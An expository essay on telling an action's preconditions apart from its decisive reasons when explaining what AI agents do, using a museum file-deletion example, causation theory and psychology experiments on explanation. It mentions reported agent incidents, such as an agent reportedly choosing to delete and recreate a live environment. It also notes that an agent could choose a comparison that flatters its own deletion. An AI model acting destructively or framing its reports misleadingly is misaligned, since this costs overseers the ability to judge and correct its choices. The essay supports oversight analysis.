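# Necessary preconditions and decisive reasons in explanations of what AI agents do

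## The difference between what makes an action possible and what makes an agent choose it

An AI agent is a system, now usually one that runs on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, moving files, sending messages and making purchases. The people responsible for an agent often need to know why it did something. An explanation can list the conditions that made the action possible, or it can say what led the agent to choose that action over others it could have taken. Philosophers drew this distinction for causes of every kind long before AI agents existed. It matters for agents because an explanation that covers only what made an action possible can be entirely true and still leave open whether the agent chose badly.

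In an invented case, a museum uses an agent to keep its shared drive from filling up. When someone tells the agent to free space, it goes through the folders that nobody has opened for a year. If it takes a folder's name to mean that the files are temporary, it deletes the folder. Otherwise it archives the folder by compressing it and moving it to cheaper storage. One night it deletes a folder named "Temporary exhibitions", which held the loan agreements for six years of shows. Archiving the folder would have freed nearly as much space and lost nothing.

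Someone who asks why might hear any of four explanations, all of them true.

| Explanation | Does archiving need it too? | Would changing it have switched the choice to archiving? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had write access to the drive | Yes | No, the agent could have done neither |
| The folder existed | Yes | No, there would have been nothing to archive |
| Someone told the agent to free space | Yes, under the agent's rule | No, the agent would have left the folder alone |
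| The agent read the label as "temporary" | No | Yes |

Write access and the folder's existence are *preconditions* (also called enabling conditions), which must hold for an action to be possible. According to Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014) in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, "A enables B" in everyday use means that B can happen given A, while "A causes B" means that B does happen given A. The misread label is a *decisive reason*, a factor that made the difference between the action taken and a named alternative. That alternative, here archiving, is the *foil*, the "that" in "why this rather than that?"

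The instruction to free space is harder to classify. It is not strictly a precondition, because an agent with write access could have deleted the folder without being asked. It is a reason, but as much for archiving the folder as for deleting it, so it does not explain why the agent chose deletion over archiving.

Explanations of what agents do often mix the preconditions for an action with the reasons for choosing it. According to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), most earlier work on agents with opaque inner workings answered "why" questions by listing the agent's beliefs. If an agent deletes a folder, such a list might include "I can write to this drive" and "this folder holds temporary files" without showing that the first only made the deletion possible, while the second was the reason for it.

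### The removal test

The *removal test*, which checks whether the action would still have occurred without a given factor, can't separate the four explanations here because all of them pass it. For example, the agent would have deleted nothing without write access, and it would not have deleted this folder without the misreading. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

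Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, make the same point with a plane crash. The plane would not have crashed if its guidance system had worked, or if there had been no gravity. The guidance failure and gravity were each necessary for the crash and together sufficient for it, yet no investigator reports gravity as the cause.

Restating the test in terms of probability doesn't fix it. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred. For the museum's agent, this probability is 1 in every row of the table.

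The companion measure, the probability of sufficiency, looks more promising. It is the probability that introducing a factor would have produced the outcome in cases where both were absent. If the agent reads one old folder name in ten as "temporary", granting write access where it was missing would lead to deletion about one time in ten. Changing the agent's reading of a label to "temporary" would lead to deletion nearly every time, as long as access and instructions are normally in place. But this gap depends on how common the labels are. On a drive where almost every old folder is marked temporary, write access would score about as high as the label, and it still wouldn't explain why the agent deleted a folder instead of archiving it.

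The rows differ in what happens instead of the deletion. If the agent had no write access, nothing would happen to the folder, but if the misreading were corrected, the agent would archive it.

### Why a precondition carries no information about the choice

There is a short proof that preconditions cannot account for a selection. Let P be a condition that holds whenever action *a* is available. Then "*a* is available and P holds" describes exactly the same situations as "*a* is available", and so

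Pr(*a* chosen | *a* available, P)
= Pr(*a* chosen, *a* available, P) / Pr(*a* available, P)
= Pr(*a* chosen, *a* available) / Pr(*a* available)
= Pr(*a* chosen | *a* available).

In the museum, the agent deletes one in ten of the old folders it is able to delete. Knowing that it had write access, that the folder existed and that the drive was online doesn't change the chance that it deletes a given folder. A longer list of preconditions wouldn't change it either, because several preconditions together are still a precondition. But knowing that the agent read the label as "temporary" raises the chance to 1.

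The proof assumes that the reader already knows the action was available. Someone who believed the agent could only read files learns something, possibly something alarming, on hearing that it could delete them. They learn what the agent can do, but nothing about why it would choose to do it.

Cheng and Novick reach a similar result from frequency data. To measure a factor's causal contribution, they take the proportion of cases with the factor in which the effect occurs and subtract the corresponding proportion for cases without the factor. They include only the cases the question is about. If the factor is present in all of them, the second proportion has a denominator of zero, so the difference can't be calculated. This happens with oxygen when people compare forests that burned with forests that didn't, because oxygen is present in both. Oxygen can count as the cause of a fire when the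 comparison is with a laboratory that normally keeps it out.

Khemlani and colleagues object that an enabling condition need not be constant. In one of their examples, a fertiliser makes poor flowers thrive, but only in good sunlight. Sunlight is the enabler even though both factors vary. The proof is still valid, because it requires only that P be true whenever the action is available. But the objection matters for anyone who reads logs. If the museum's agent has write access to half of the drives, then every deletion in the logs comes from a drive with write access, and a statistical tool will correctly report access as a predictor of deletion, even though access has nothing to do with how the agent chooses between deleting and archiving.

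### Harder cases

Facts about what was possible sometimes belong in the answer. Suppose the archive had been full that night and the agent deletes whatever it cannot archive. A precondition of the foil, archiving, would then have failed, and that can be the whole reason for the deletion, even if the agent read the label correctly. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, includes such facts in a method for explaining agents that choose from explicitly stored beliefs, goals and plans. One such agent goes to a shop for coffee because the colleague with the office coffee machine is out. Winikoff counts the money in the agent's pocket among the things that made the trip possible, and the colleague's absence among the reasons for choosing it.

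A precondition that the foil does not share is harder to classify. Suppose deleting a folder requires an administrator's right but archiving it doesn't, and the agent archives the folder if it loses that right. By the two questions in the table, the right counts as decisive, and in a sense it was, because it made deletion an option. But the proof still applies. Among cases where the agent can delete, knowing that it has the right doesn't help predict whether it will.

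Winikoff's method also keeps preconditions in its explanations. Its explanation of why an agent fetched its own staff card instead of a colleague's is that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it. Only the preference helps to predict what the agent will do when both cards are available.

An action is *overdetermined* when two or more factors were each enough to produce it, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Suppose the agent also deletes every old folder above 50 gigabytes, and "Temporary exhibitions" held 80. The agent would still have deleted the folder if it had read the label correctly, or if the folder had been small. The removal test, which earlier excluded no factors, now wrongly excludes both. The usual repair is to remove one factor and then test the other. If the folder is small, the agent deletes it only when it misreads the label.

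Sometimes one sufficient factor takes effect first and prevents another from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her. Had her credit been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Because neither change alone alters the outcome, the removal test finds no cause, although the bank plainly rejected her for her gender. The analyst gets the right answer by holding fixed that Alice never failed a credit check and then varying her gender.

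Finding which facts to hold fixed takes a lot of computation, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues sample combinations instead of searching them all, so they may miss a rare one that matters. If the museum repairs only the label reading, the size rule will still delete the next large exhibition folder.

All of these verdicts depend on the foil, the alternative with which the action is contrasted. If we ask why the agent deleted the folder rather than leaving it alone, the answer is the instruction to free space, which was excluded earlier. If we ask why it deleted the folder that night rather than a month before, the answer is that the folder had just passed a year unopened. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel in which a reporter asked the bank robber Willie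 Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all.

People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why an agent did something. Winikoff's method then keeps every factor that bears on at least one possible foil, which is safe but makes explanations longer. It seems better to have the questioner say what they expected to happen.

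### What it takes to catch a bad choice

That questioner is often an *overseer*, a person or system that reviews an agent's actions and can object to, correct or stop them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide, and intervene. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which people must have the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. For an agent's choices, this means the overseer must notice that a choice was bad, diagnose what went wrong, and choose a remedy that fits.

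Listing an action's preconditions doesn't help people notice mistakes. If a museum's AI agent deletes 200 folders in a month and should have archived three of them, the preconditions are the same for all 200 deletions. The agent's stated reasons differ, and they can expose the mistakes if they are its real reasons. "Read 'render_cache_tmp' as temporary files" looks fine, but anyone who works at a museum would see the problem with "read 'Temporary exhibitions' as temporary files."

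Diagnosing the problem also requires knowing the agent's reason, because a misread label, a full archive and a size rule all leave the same empty space on the drive but need different fixes.

Preconditions are especially useful for finding remedies. Revoking write access prevents every bad deletion, whatever the reason for it, though it also prevents the archiving that the museum wants. Amazon changed a precondition after an outage at its cloud business in December 2025, when it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The cause of the outage was disputed. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times cited an anonymous source who said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejected the newspaper's account, blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer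 tool.

That safeguard is sensible and would limit the damage from many kinds of mistake. But if the anonymous account is right, misconfigured access explains only how the agent was able to delete the environment. We still don't know why the agent preferred deletion to a smaller repair, or what it would do on a system where it properly has access.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers both what makes an action possible and what makes an agent choose it. It sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as giving an agent more tools than its task needs; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. These categories are meant to point to a corrective action. Aviation investigators already use a scheme that puts "preconditions for unsafe acts" on a separate level from the unsafe acts.

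Some explanations serve neither purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a November 2026 case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and told their owner that it had done so "through my own carelessness". This apology gives the professor nothing to change. By contrast, the headline of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* names a specific cause. Junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another, so this diagnosis suggests a check to run before the next deletion.

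To establish why an agent acted, a study therefore has to vary the suspected factor while leaving the agent's alternatives open. For the museum, that means changing only the folder's name, keeping the write access, the instruction and the free space in the archive the same, and watching what the agent does. An experiment in which revoking access stops the deletions has identified only a precondition. Methods that score parts of an agent's input by how much its output depends on them, such as saliency maps, may also pick out preconditions rather than reasons. If the agent deletes the folder under both names, the label may be irrelevant, or the size rule may have been enough by itself. Distinguishing between these explanations requires another run with a smaller folder.

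## Philosophical accounts of how one cause is singled out

An engineer can rerun the museum's agent under changed conditions to find the factors that the deletion depended on. Someone must then decide which of them to report as the reason. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether anything beyond convenience guides that decision.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Law of Causation*, a chapter of his *A System of Logic* (1843), that the real cause of an event is the whole set of its conditions, and that nobody has the right to give that name to one condition and deny it to the others. When a man eats a dish and dies, people call the dish the cause, but his death also depended on his bodily constitution, his state of health and perhaps the state of the air. The dish stands out because eating it was an event that completed the set, while the other conditions were states that might have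 lasted for years. But people don't always pick an event, and Mill wrote of the "capricious manner" in which they choose among conditions. They can just as properly say that a stone sinks in water because of the earth, because it is near enough to the earth, or because it is heavier than the same volume of water.

A reviewer objected that nobody calls a person's muscles the cause of a leap, although no one can leap without them. Mill replied that people leave out what the hearer already knows, but would mention it if a suitable comparison made it relevant. If Faust and Mephistopheles both took poison, one might say that Faust died because he had a body, while Mephistopheles survived because he was a spirit. Having a body is clearly a precondition of dying by poison, yet it becomes the right answer when the question compares Faust with a spirit. Mill seems not to have noticed that the comparison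 determines which condition is selected in this case, so the selection is not capricious.

### The match and the oxygen

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré disagreed with Mill in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that when courts separate causes from "mere conditions" to decide who is liable, judges use the same principles that everyone uses outside court. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, sorts these principles into three requirements for counting a factor as a cause when the harm would not have happened without it. First, the factor must be a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition, meaning one that is not part of the usual state of the thing in question. Second, a condition must be abnormal from the inquirer's point of view. Third, no later act or coincidence may have replaced the factor as the cause, as happens when someone deliberately pours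 petrol on another person's dying fire. So if an arsonist burns down a house, lighting the match is a cause because it is a voluntary act, and the oxygen is a mere condition because houses normally contain it.

Which cause people single out can depend on their point of view. A man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife is used to the ulcer and blames the parsnips, while his doctor knows that most people eat parsnips without trouble and blames the ulcer.

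The philosopher J. L. Mackie called the background to questions about causes the *causal field*. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) uses the term for the necessary conditions that people take for granted when they ask for a cause. The term doesn't explain why, when a match starts a fire, the oxygen belongs in the background and the match does not.

Hart and Honoré held that we single out a condition as the cause because it is abnormal. Lipton finds this criterion too strict in some cases and too loose in others. It is too strict because pneumonia can be the cause of an old man's death even though many old people die of it, and parsnips would still explain a man's indigestion if he ate them at every meal. It is too loose in the case of a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. The speeding was abnormal, and without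 it the driver would have reached the junction at another moment and missed the lorry, but nobody would call it a cause of the crash. According to Lipton, this is because the earlier speeding did not make a collision more likely.

In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on psychological experiments to argue that people follow Hart and Honoré's principles of abnormality and choice. This evidence supports the principles as a description of how people talk about causes, but it does not refute Lipton's counterexamples.

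### "Why this rather than that?"

Bas van Fraassen looked for the principle of selection in the question instead of in the causes. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "why the apple rather than some other fruit?" or "why did he eat it rather than hand it back to Eve?" That he was hungry is a good answer to the question about handing it back and a poor one to the question about other fruit. Van Fraassen's *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980) therefore defines a why-question by three items:

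Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the *topic*, the thing that happened. X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines the kind of reason wanted, such as a motive, a preceding event or a function. Someone who answers "because A" claims that P is true, that every other member of X is false, and that A is true and relevant in the way R specifies.

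Whether a why-question has an answer can depend on the contrast class, X. Paresis is a brain disease that strikes a minority of people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If someone asks why the same man has paresis just after learning that every member of his country club has had untreated syphilis, there is no answer. His medical history is the same in both cases, but the contrast class has changed from his brothers to the other members of the club.

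R also matters, and it can make a list of preconditions the correct answer. Suppose a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. If the father wanted to know whether they were expecting company, the son is being cheeky. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit, the son has told him what he needed to know. Similarly, an engineer testing a permission system might ask why a deletion went through and want to know only which permissions allowed it.

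Van Fraassen admitted that it is hard to say when an answer favours the topic over its alternatives. He discusses a proposal by Bengt Hansson, on which A is a good answer if

Pr(P | A) > the average of Pr(P′ | A) over the members P′ of X.

But nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers. Recovery is therefore far more probable than non-recovery given the vitamin, so by this standard the vitamin explains the recovery even if it has no effect.

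Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, avoids this by requiring a cause. His account, which philosophers call the Difference Condition, holds that explaining why P happened rather than Q means citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. For example, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis if only Smith had syphilis, but not if both men had it. The condition resembles Mill's own "method of difference" for discovering causes, in which an experimenter compares two situations that are alike in every respect but one.

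Lipton's account differs from an earlier one by David Lewis in its use of the word "counterpart". Lewis held that explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. For example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Having friends at Monash doesn't explain the choice, since he had friends at Oxford too. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still have caused him to go to Monash, and it still would not have caused him to go to Oxford. It would therefore pass Lewis's test, although it would no longer explain his choice. Lipton's condition excludes it because Oxford's invitation would be its counterpart.

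This matters for software, where permissions are often granted separately. Suppose the museum had given its agent one permission to delete and another to archive. The permission to delete would not have helped the agent archive anything, so on Lewis's account it would explain why the agent deleted the folder rather than archiving it. On Lipton's account it would not, because the agent had a corresponding permission to archive.

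Lipton conceded that he had no principled definition of a counterpart. He also saw a difficulty with cases that offer only one real situation. When mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is no second thermometer in which it fell. He suggested that comparing Smith with Jones often substitutes for comparing Smith with himself as he would have been without the disease. That would be the ideal experiment, but nobody can rerun Smith's life, so people use Jones. An engineer with a copy of the agent and the folder can come close to the experiment that Lipton thought impossible.

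He also gives a practical reason for asking contrastive questions. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete account of the causes will include many that the car needs to run. Removing one of those may stop the smoke by stopping the engine. Someone who asks why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to learn what to repair.

Hilton, a psychologist, treats the same selection as a matter of conversation. In his model, a person explains an event by comparing it with a case in which it did not happen. The explanation is the factor that differs between the two cases, and both speakers presuppose whatever the cases have in common. His example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. The war between the two countries was necessary for the decision, but it doesn't explain why the United States chose the bomb over conventional means, because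 the war was part of both options. The explanation is the number of people the Allies expected to die in an island-by-island campaign. If the question is instead why the United States bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 it had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Contrast narrows the list of candidate causes, but a candidate that fits the contrast may still have played no part. Donald Davidson raised this problem for human action in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, someone who wants both to help a friend and to impress an onlooker may lend the friend money only to impress the onlooker, even though the wish to help is also a reason to lend it.

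Davidson argued that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the action. Many philosophers of the time held instead that giving a person's reason means describing the action in a way that makes sense of it, and that this has nothing to do with causes. Davidson answered that they could not distinguish the reason a person acted on from one the person merely had, because both make sense of the action.

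The museum's agent could be in the same position. Suppose its settings also tell it to delete duplicates, and an intact copy of "Temporary exhibitions" exists on another drive. "It was a duplicate" would then be true, and would justify deletion and favour it over archiving. But if the agent never checked for copies, that explanation would still be wrong. An overseer who accepted it would think the agent's choice was sound, when the agent had only been lucky. A good fit between a reason and an action is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted on that reason.

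### A model with two equations

The difference between having a reason and acting on it is causal, so a formal account of causes should help. The most influential one in computer science, from *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008), uses *structural models*. In these models, an equation sets the value of each variable from the values of others, and an analyst can override one equation while leaving the rest in place.

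A factor is an *actual cause* of an outcome in their sense if it meets three conditions. First, both the factor and the outcome occurred. Second, changing the factor would have prevented the outcome. The analyst may test this while holding certain other variables at chosen values, as long as doing so would not have changed the outcome with the factor left as it was. Third, the factor has no unnecessary parts, so "lighting a match and sneezing" is not an actual cause of a fire.

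Two equations are enough to model the museum's case. Let W be 1 if the agent has write access and L be 1 if it reads the label as "temporary". Let D be 1 if the agent deletes the folder and A be 1 if it archives the folder.

D = W × L

A = W × (1 − L)

| W | L | D | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Deletes (what happened) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Archives |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Does nothing |
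| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does nothing |

Changing either L (the misreading) or W (write access) from 1 to 0 changes D (the deletion) from 1 to 0, so both are actual causes of the deletion. The definition has no clause that distinguishes them.

Halpern and Pearl let whoever builds the model decide what can count as a cause. Only variables with their own equations can be causes, and variables whose values come from outside the model are background. If an analyst leaves oxygen out of a model of a forest fire, or takes its level as given, it cannot be a cause. It can be one if the analyst gives it an equation, which might be sensible for fires on Mount Everest. They consider this an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the situation better. It also means that the choice Mill complained of is made at the start of the inquiry instead of the end.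 For example, an analyst who gives write access its own equation will find that it caused the deletion.

In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl make explanation depend on what the questioner knows. They define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the questioner is not certain of and that would be an actual cause if true. Write access therefore doesn't count as an explanation for anyone who already knew the agent had it, much as Mill left the muscles out of the explanation of a leap. But for an overseer who didn't know, write access would count as a full explanation, even though it wouldn't help them understand the agent's choice.

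Miller's definition of a contrastive cause uses the foil instead. It builds on Halpern and Pearl's definition, and *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates it as a relation between two pairs. One pair is the fact and the foil, and the other is the value a variable had and an alternative value. The value it had must be at least part of a cause of the fact, and the alternative value must be at least part of a cause of the foil in some altered version of the situation. The two values must differ, and a last condition keeps the answer from leaving out relevant differences.

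If deletion is the fact and archiving is the foil, the answer is the label alone. For the label, L = 1 helped cause the deletion and L = 0 would have caused archiving, so the values differ and the pair qualifies. For write access, W = 1 helped cause the deletion, but the table shows that archiving needs W = 1 too, so the values are the same and write access is excluded.

If the foil is doing nothing, write access now qualifies and the label no longer does, because setting W to 0 makes the agent do nothing, while setting L to 0 makes it archive the folder. Miller's definition therefore excludes only the preconditions that the fact shares with the foil. An overseer who wants to know about the agent's choice has to name a foil that the agent could have chosen.

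### When abnormality and contrast disagree

Abnormality and contrast often select the same factor, which makes it hard to tell which of them explains why that factor is singled out. They select different factors if the agent holds its powers by mistake. Suppose the museum meant to give the agent access only to its own working files, but last week an administrator ticked the wrong box and gave it administrator rights over the whole drive. The agent needs those rights both to delete the folder "Temporary exhibitions" and to archive it. It reads the folder's name the way it has always read names containing "temporary", and deletes the folder.

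By Hart and Honoré's standard, the cause is the mistaken grant of rights, because it was the only thing out of the ordinary; such misreadings were normal for the agent. If the question is why the agent acted as it did rather than archiving, the cause is the misreading, because the rights are common to both outcomes and so can't explain the difference.

The person in charge of security needs to know about the mistaken rights, which a contrast with archiving would leave out. But abnormality gives the wrong result for judging the agent's choice, because a better agent with the same rights would have archived the folder. If the museum later decided to grant the rights on purpose, they would no longer be abnormal, but the bad deletions would continue. A fault that an agent commits every time is normal for that agent, so looking for what is unusual tends to miss the faults that do the most damage.

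A defender of abnormality could say that the misreading is abnormal too, because agents are supposed to read labels correctly. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it replaces what usually happens with what ought to happen. It also makes both factors abnormal, so abnormality no longer selects between them. A contrastive account can still single out the mistaken grant of rights by changing the foil, because the grant explains why the drive accepted the agent's command rather than refusing it. This suggests that when people appeal to abnormality, they are guessing that the unstated foil is the normal course of events. That is often a good guess when no one has said what the comparison is, but an overseer who has a particular alternative in mind doesn't need it.

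### Objections to contrastive accounts

If the foil settles the answer, whoever chooses the foil has a lot of influence over the answer. Van Fraassen quotes Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal road accident, in which the doctor gives the cause as haemorrhage, the barrister as the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and the town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen adds that these answers can't simply be combined, because the planner holds the brakes constant and varies the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder does the opposite.

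An explainer could exploit this freedom. In Hilton's example, saving lives justifies using the atomic bomb only when compared with a long conventional campaign. It doesn't explain why the United States did not first demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited site. Likewise, an agent that deleted files will look better if it compares the deletion with letting the drive fill up than if it compares it with archiving the files.

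The usual reply is that a foil is part of the question and cannot make a false answer true. Van Fraassen held that context chooses only among factors that science already counts as relevant. But a true answer can still mislead a questioner who doesn't notice that someone else supplied the foil, which is another reason for overseers to state their own.

Another worry is that some why-questions may have no foil. A physicist who derives an event from laws and starting conditions seems to explain it by showing that it had to happen, without comparing it with anything. Yet *Explanation and determination* (2011) calls it commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve contrasts, and the philosopher Khalifa describes himself as a "card-carrying" believer in this view. Lipton accepts that showing that an event had to happen is one legitimate aim of explanation, but points out that a derivation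 that does this can still miss what someone wants to know. A standard derivation of why mercury rose in a thermometer assumes that the glass stayed intact, so it cannot explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass.

Lipton also thinks that a bare "why?" is often too vague to answer. If we ask why a runner won a race, it is unclear what would have been different beforehand had he lost, because he could have lost in countless ways. It becomes much clearer if we specify who would have beaten him. This shows that foils are useful, but not that every question has one. Whether every question has one hardly matters for an agent's choices, since a choice is already between alternatives.

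Overdetermination is a harder case. Two huntsmen fire independently at the same moment and kill a third person, and either shot would have been enough. By the but-for test, neither caused the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* records Mackie's reply, that the two shots together are the cause, and explains that this doesn't satisfy lawyers because a court has to establish each man's responsibility separately. Some legal theorists therefore prefer the "NESS" test, under which a factor counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient. Each shot passes because it is necessary to a sufficient set that leaves out the other. Halpern and Pearl reach the same verdict for two arsonists whose matches would each have burned down the forest, because the fire depends on either match when the analyst holds the other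 unlit.

Both methods still count each factor as a cause, but neither settles how to answer a contrastive question. Lipton listed cases with several differences among the problems his account left open. If the museum's size rule would also have deleted the folder, the misreading is still an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, so an explanation that mentions only the misreading is true but misleading. To explain why the agent deleted the folder rather than archiving it, one has to give both factors and add that either alone was enough.

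With human decisions, it may be impossible to establish even that much. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that many reasons bear on a decision, and sometimes we know only that together they were enough to lead the person to make it.

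## Experiments on how people explain actions

Philosophers mostly test accounts of explanation against their own judgements about cases like the parsnips and the syphilis. Psychologists have put similar cases to large numbers of people and recorded which explanations they give and prefer, and what they conclude from the ones they hear. The same habits affect what human overseers will conclude from an explanation of an agent's action.

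### Goals and preconditions

Leddo and colleagues asked people to rate how probable various factors were as causes of actions, such as Fred going to a restaurant. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, participants rated Fred's hunger above the money in his pocket, and rated the two together higher still. The review treats this as a case of the conjunction fallacy, because two facts can never be more probable together than either is alone. A more charitable reading is that participants were judging how likely each explanation made the visit. Hunger and money together do make a restaurant visit more likely than hunger alone.

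In studies published in 1997 and 1998, the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton asked people how good explanations were as well as how probable. According to the review, people again judged the goal and the precondition together to be more probable than the goal alone. Yet for normal, expected actions they preferred the goal alone as an explanation, unless the precondition was unlikely to hold. Adding true preconditions to an explanation may therefore make it seem more probable without making it better.

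*Constraints on equifinality* (McClure, Densley and colleagues, 2001) examined when goals explain events better than preconditions do. Equifinality is the idea that someone with a goal will reach it by one route or another, so the goal explains the result whichever route they take. In two studies, participants judged goals and preconditions as explanations for moderate and extreme desirable events, and rated how controllable and how probable each event was. They judged goals to be better explanations for moderate events, but preconditions to be as good or better for extreme ones. They also saw extreme events as less controllable, and how controllable they thought an event was predicted how well they thought the goal explained it.

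Almost anyone who wants a sandwich can buy one, so wanting one is what separates the buyers from everyone else. Many people would like an island but few can afford one, so money separates the buyers. On this reading, the foil has changed from the other things the buyer could have done to the other people who would have liked to do the same. This reading is hard to distinguish from McClure's explanation, because events that need rare resources are also hard to control. Either way, the result doesn't conflict with the proof that preconditions carry no information about a choice among available actions, since a fortune explains how someone could buy an island but not why they preferred it to a yacht.

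*How people explain their own and others' behavior* proposes a related distinction between actions and outcomes. It predicts that people will explain an intentional action, such as John calling a friend, by a goal, such as wanting to invite him over. They may explain an outcome, such as John failing an exam, by his lack of study, the difficulty of the exam or bad luck. Preconditions matter more when something blocks an action. McClure and Hilton found that if Fred wants a coffee but can't afford one, his lack of money matters more in the explanation. Similarly, a full archive would explain why the museum's agent did not archive a folder.

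What an agent can do may differ from what it believes it can do. Boonzaier, McClure and Sutton (2005), in *Distinguishing the effects of beliefs and preconditions*, found that people inferred an actor's goals from the actor's beliefs about their own abilities, but relied mainly on the actual preconditions to predict whether the actor would succeed. Both inferences are useful to an overseer. If the museum's agent wrongly believes it has write access and keeps trying to delete folders, the overseer can predict from its permissions that the attempts will fail, and infer from the attempts what it would do if someone granted the access.

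Most of what software agents do is easy for them. An agent with access can delete a folder with one command, so people asking about the deletion will usually want to know what it was for rather than what made it possible.

### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes more kinds of explanation than goals and preconditions. In *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005), he argues that people explain unintentional behaviour by citing plain causes, but have three ways of explaining an intentional action. They can cite the agent's *reasons* (the beliefs and desires the agent acted on), the *causal history* of those reasons (such as the agent's upbringing or personality), or the *enabling factors* that allowed the action to succeed (such as skill, effort or opportunity). The first two examples below come from *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*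 (Knobe and Malle, 2002), and the third comes from Malle.

| Kind of explanation | A person's action | The museum's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Jessie punished her son because she thought he had broken the window | It took the files to be temporary |
| Causal history of reasons | Jessie punished her son because she is a tyrant | Its training left it with a habit of taking folder names literally |
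| Enabling factor | A player hit her free throws because she had practised all week | It had write access |

One can tell a reason from a causal history by asking whether the agent could have used it in deciding. Jessie may have thought, "My son broke the window, so I should punish him," but she would not have thought, "I am a tyrant, so I should punish my son." By this test, when Claude apologized to the law professor for deleting lecture notes "through my own carelessness," it gave no reason for the deletion and at most pointed to something in the background.

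A reason in Malle's sense need not be decisive. Freeing space counts as one of the museum agent's reasons for the deletion, although it was an equally good reason to archive. People who prefer reasons to preconditions may still accept a reason that doesn't explain why the agent chose one option over another.

The wording of a question affects which kind of answer fits. A good answer to "Why did she take the free throws?" gives her reason, so a week of practice doesn't answer it. Someone who asks "How was it possible that she hit them all?" already assumes she meant to, so practice is a good answer and wanting to win is a poor one. In the museum example, the misread label answers "Why did the agent delete the folder?", and the write access answers "How was it possible for the agent to delete the folder?" The common question "How did this happen?" could mean either, so someone who asks it may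 get a list of permissions when they wanted to know about the agent's choice.

People usually explain intentional behaviour by giving reasons. Malle puts the share at about 80% of explanations, and *Intention-aware policy graphs* cites a figure of three in four from his later work. The other explanations refer to causal histories or enabling factors.

The proportions depend on who is explaining. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) compared how people explain their own behaviour with how they explain other people's. Participants explained in their own words, and trained coders classified what they wrote or said. The table gives the average numbers of reasons and causal histories in the first four of six studies.

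| Participants and task | Explaining oneself: reasons / causal histories | Explaining others: reasons / causal histories |
|---|---|---|
| 139 students recalled behaviour they had tried to explain | 1.31 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 1.14 |
| 221 students explained set behaviours, such as telling a lie | 1.27 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.42 |
| 76 students talked in pairs about upsetting or confusing events | 1.23 / 0.21 | 0.85 / 0.40 |
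| 398 students explained surprising or puzzling actions | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.46 / 0.49 (strangers) |

In every study, people gave more reasons and fewer causal histories for their own actions than for other people's. In the fourth study, knowing the other person well or having been there when the action happened made almost no difference.

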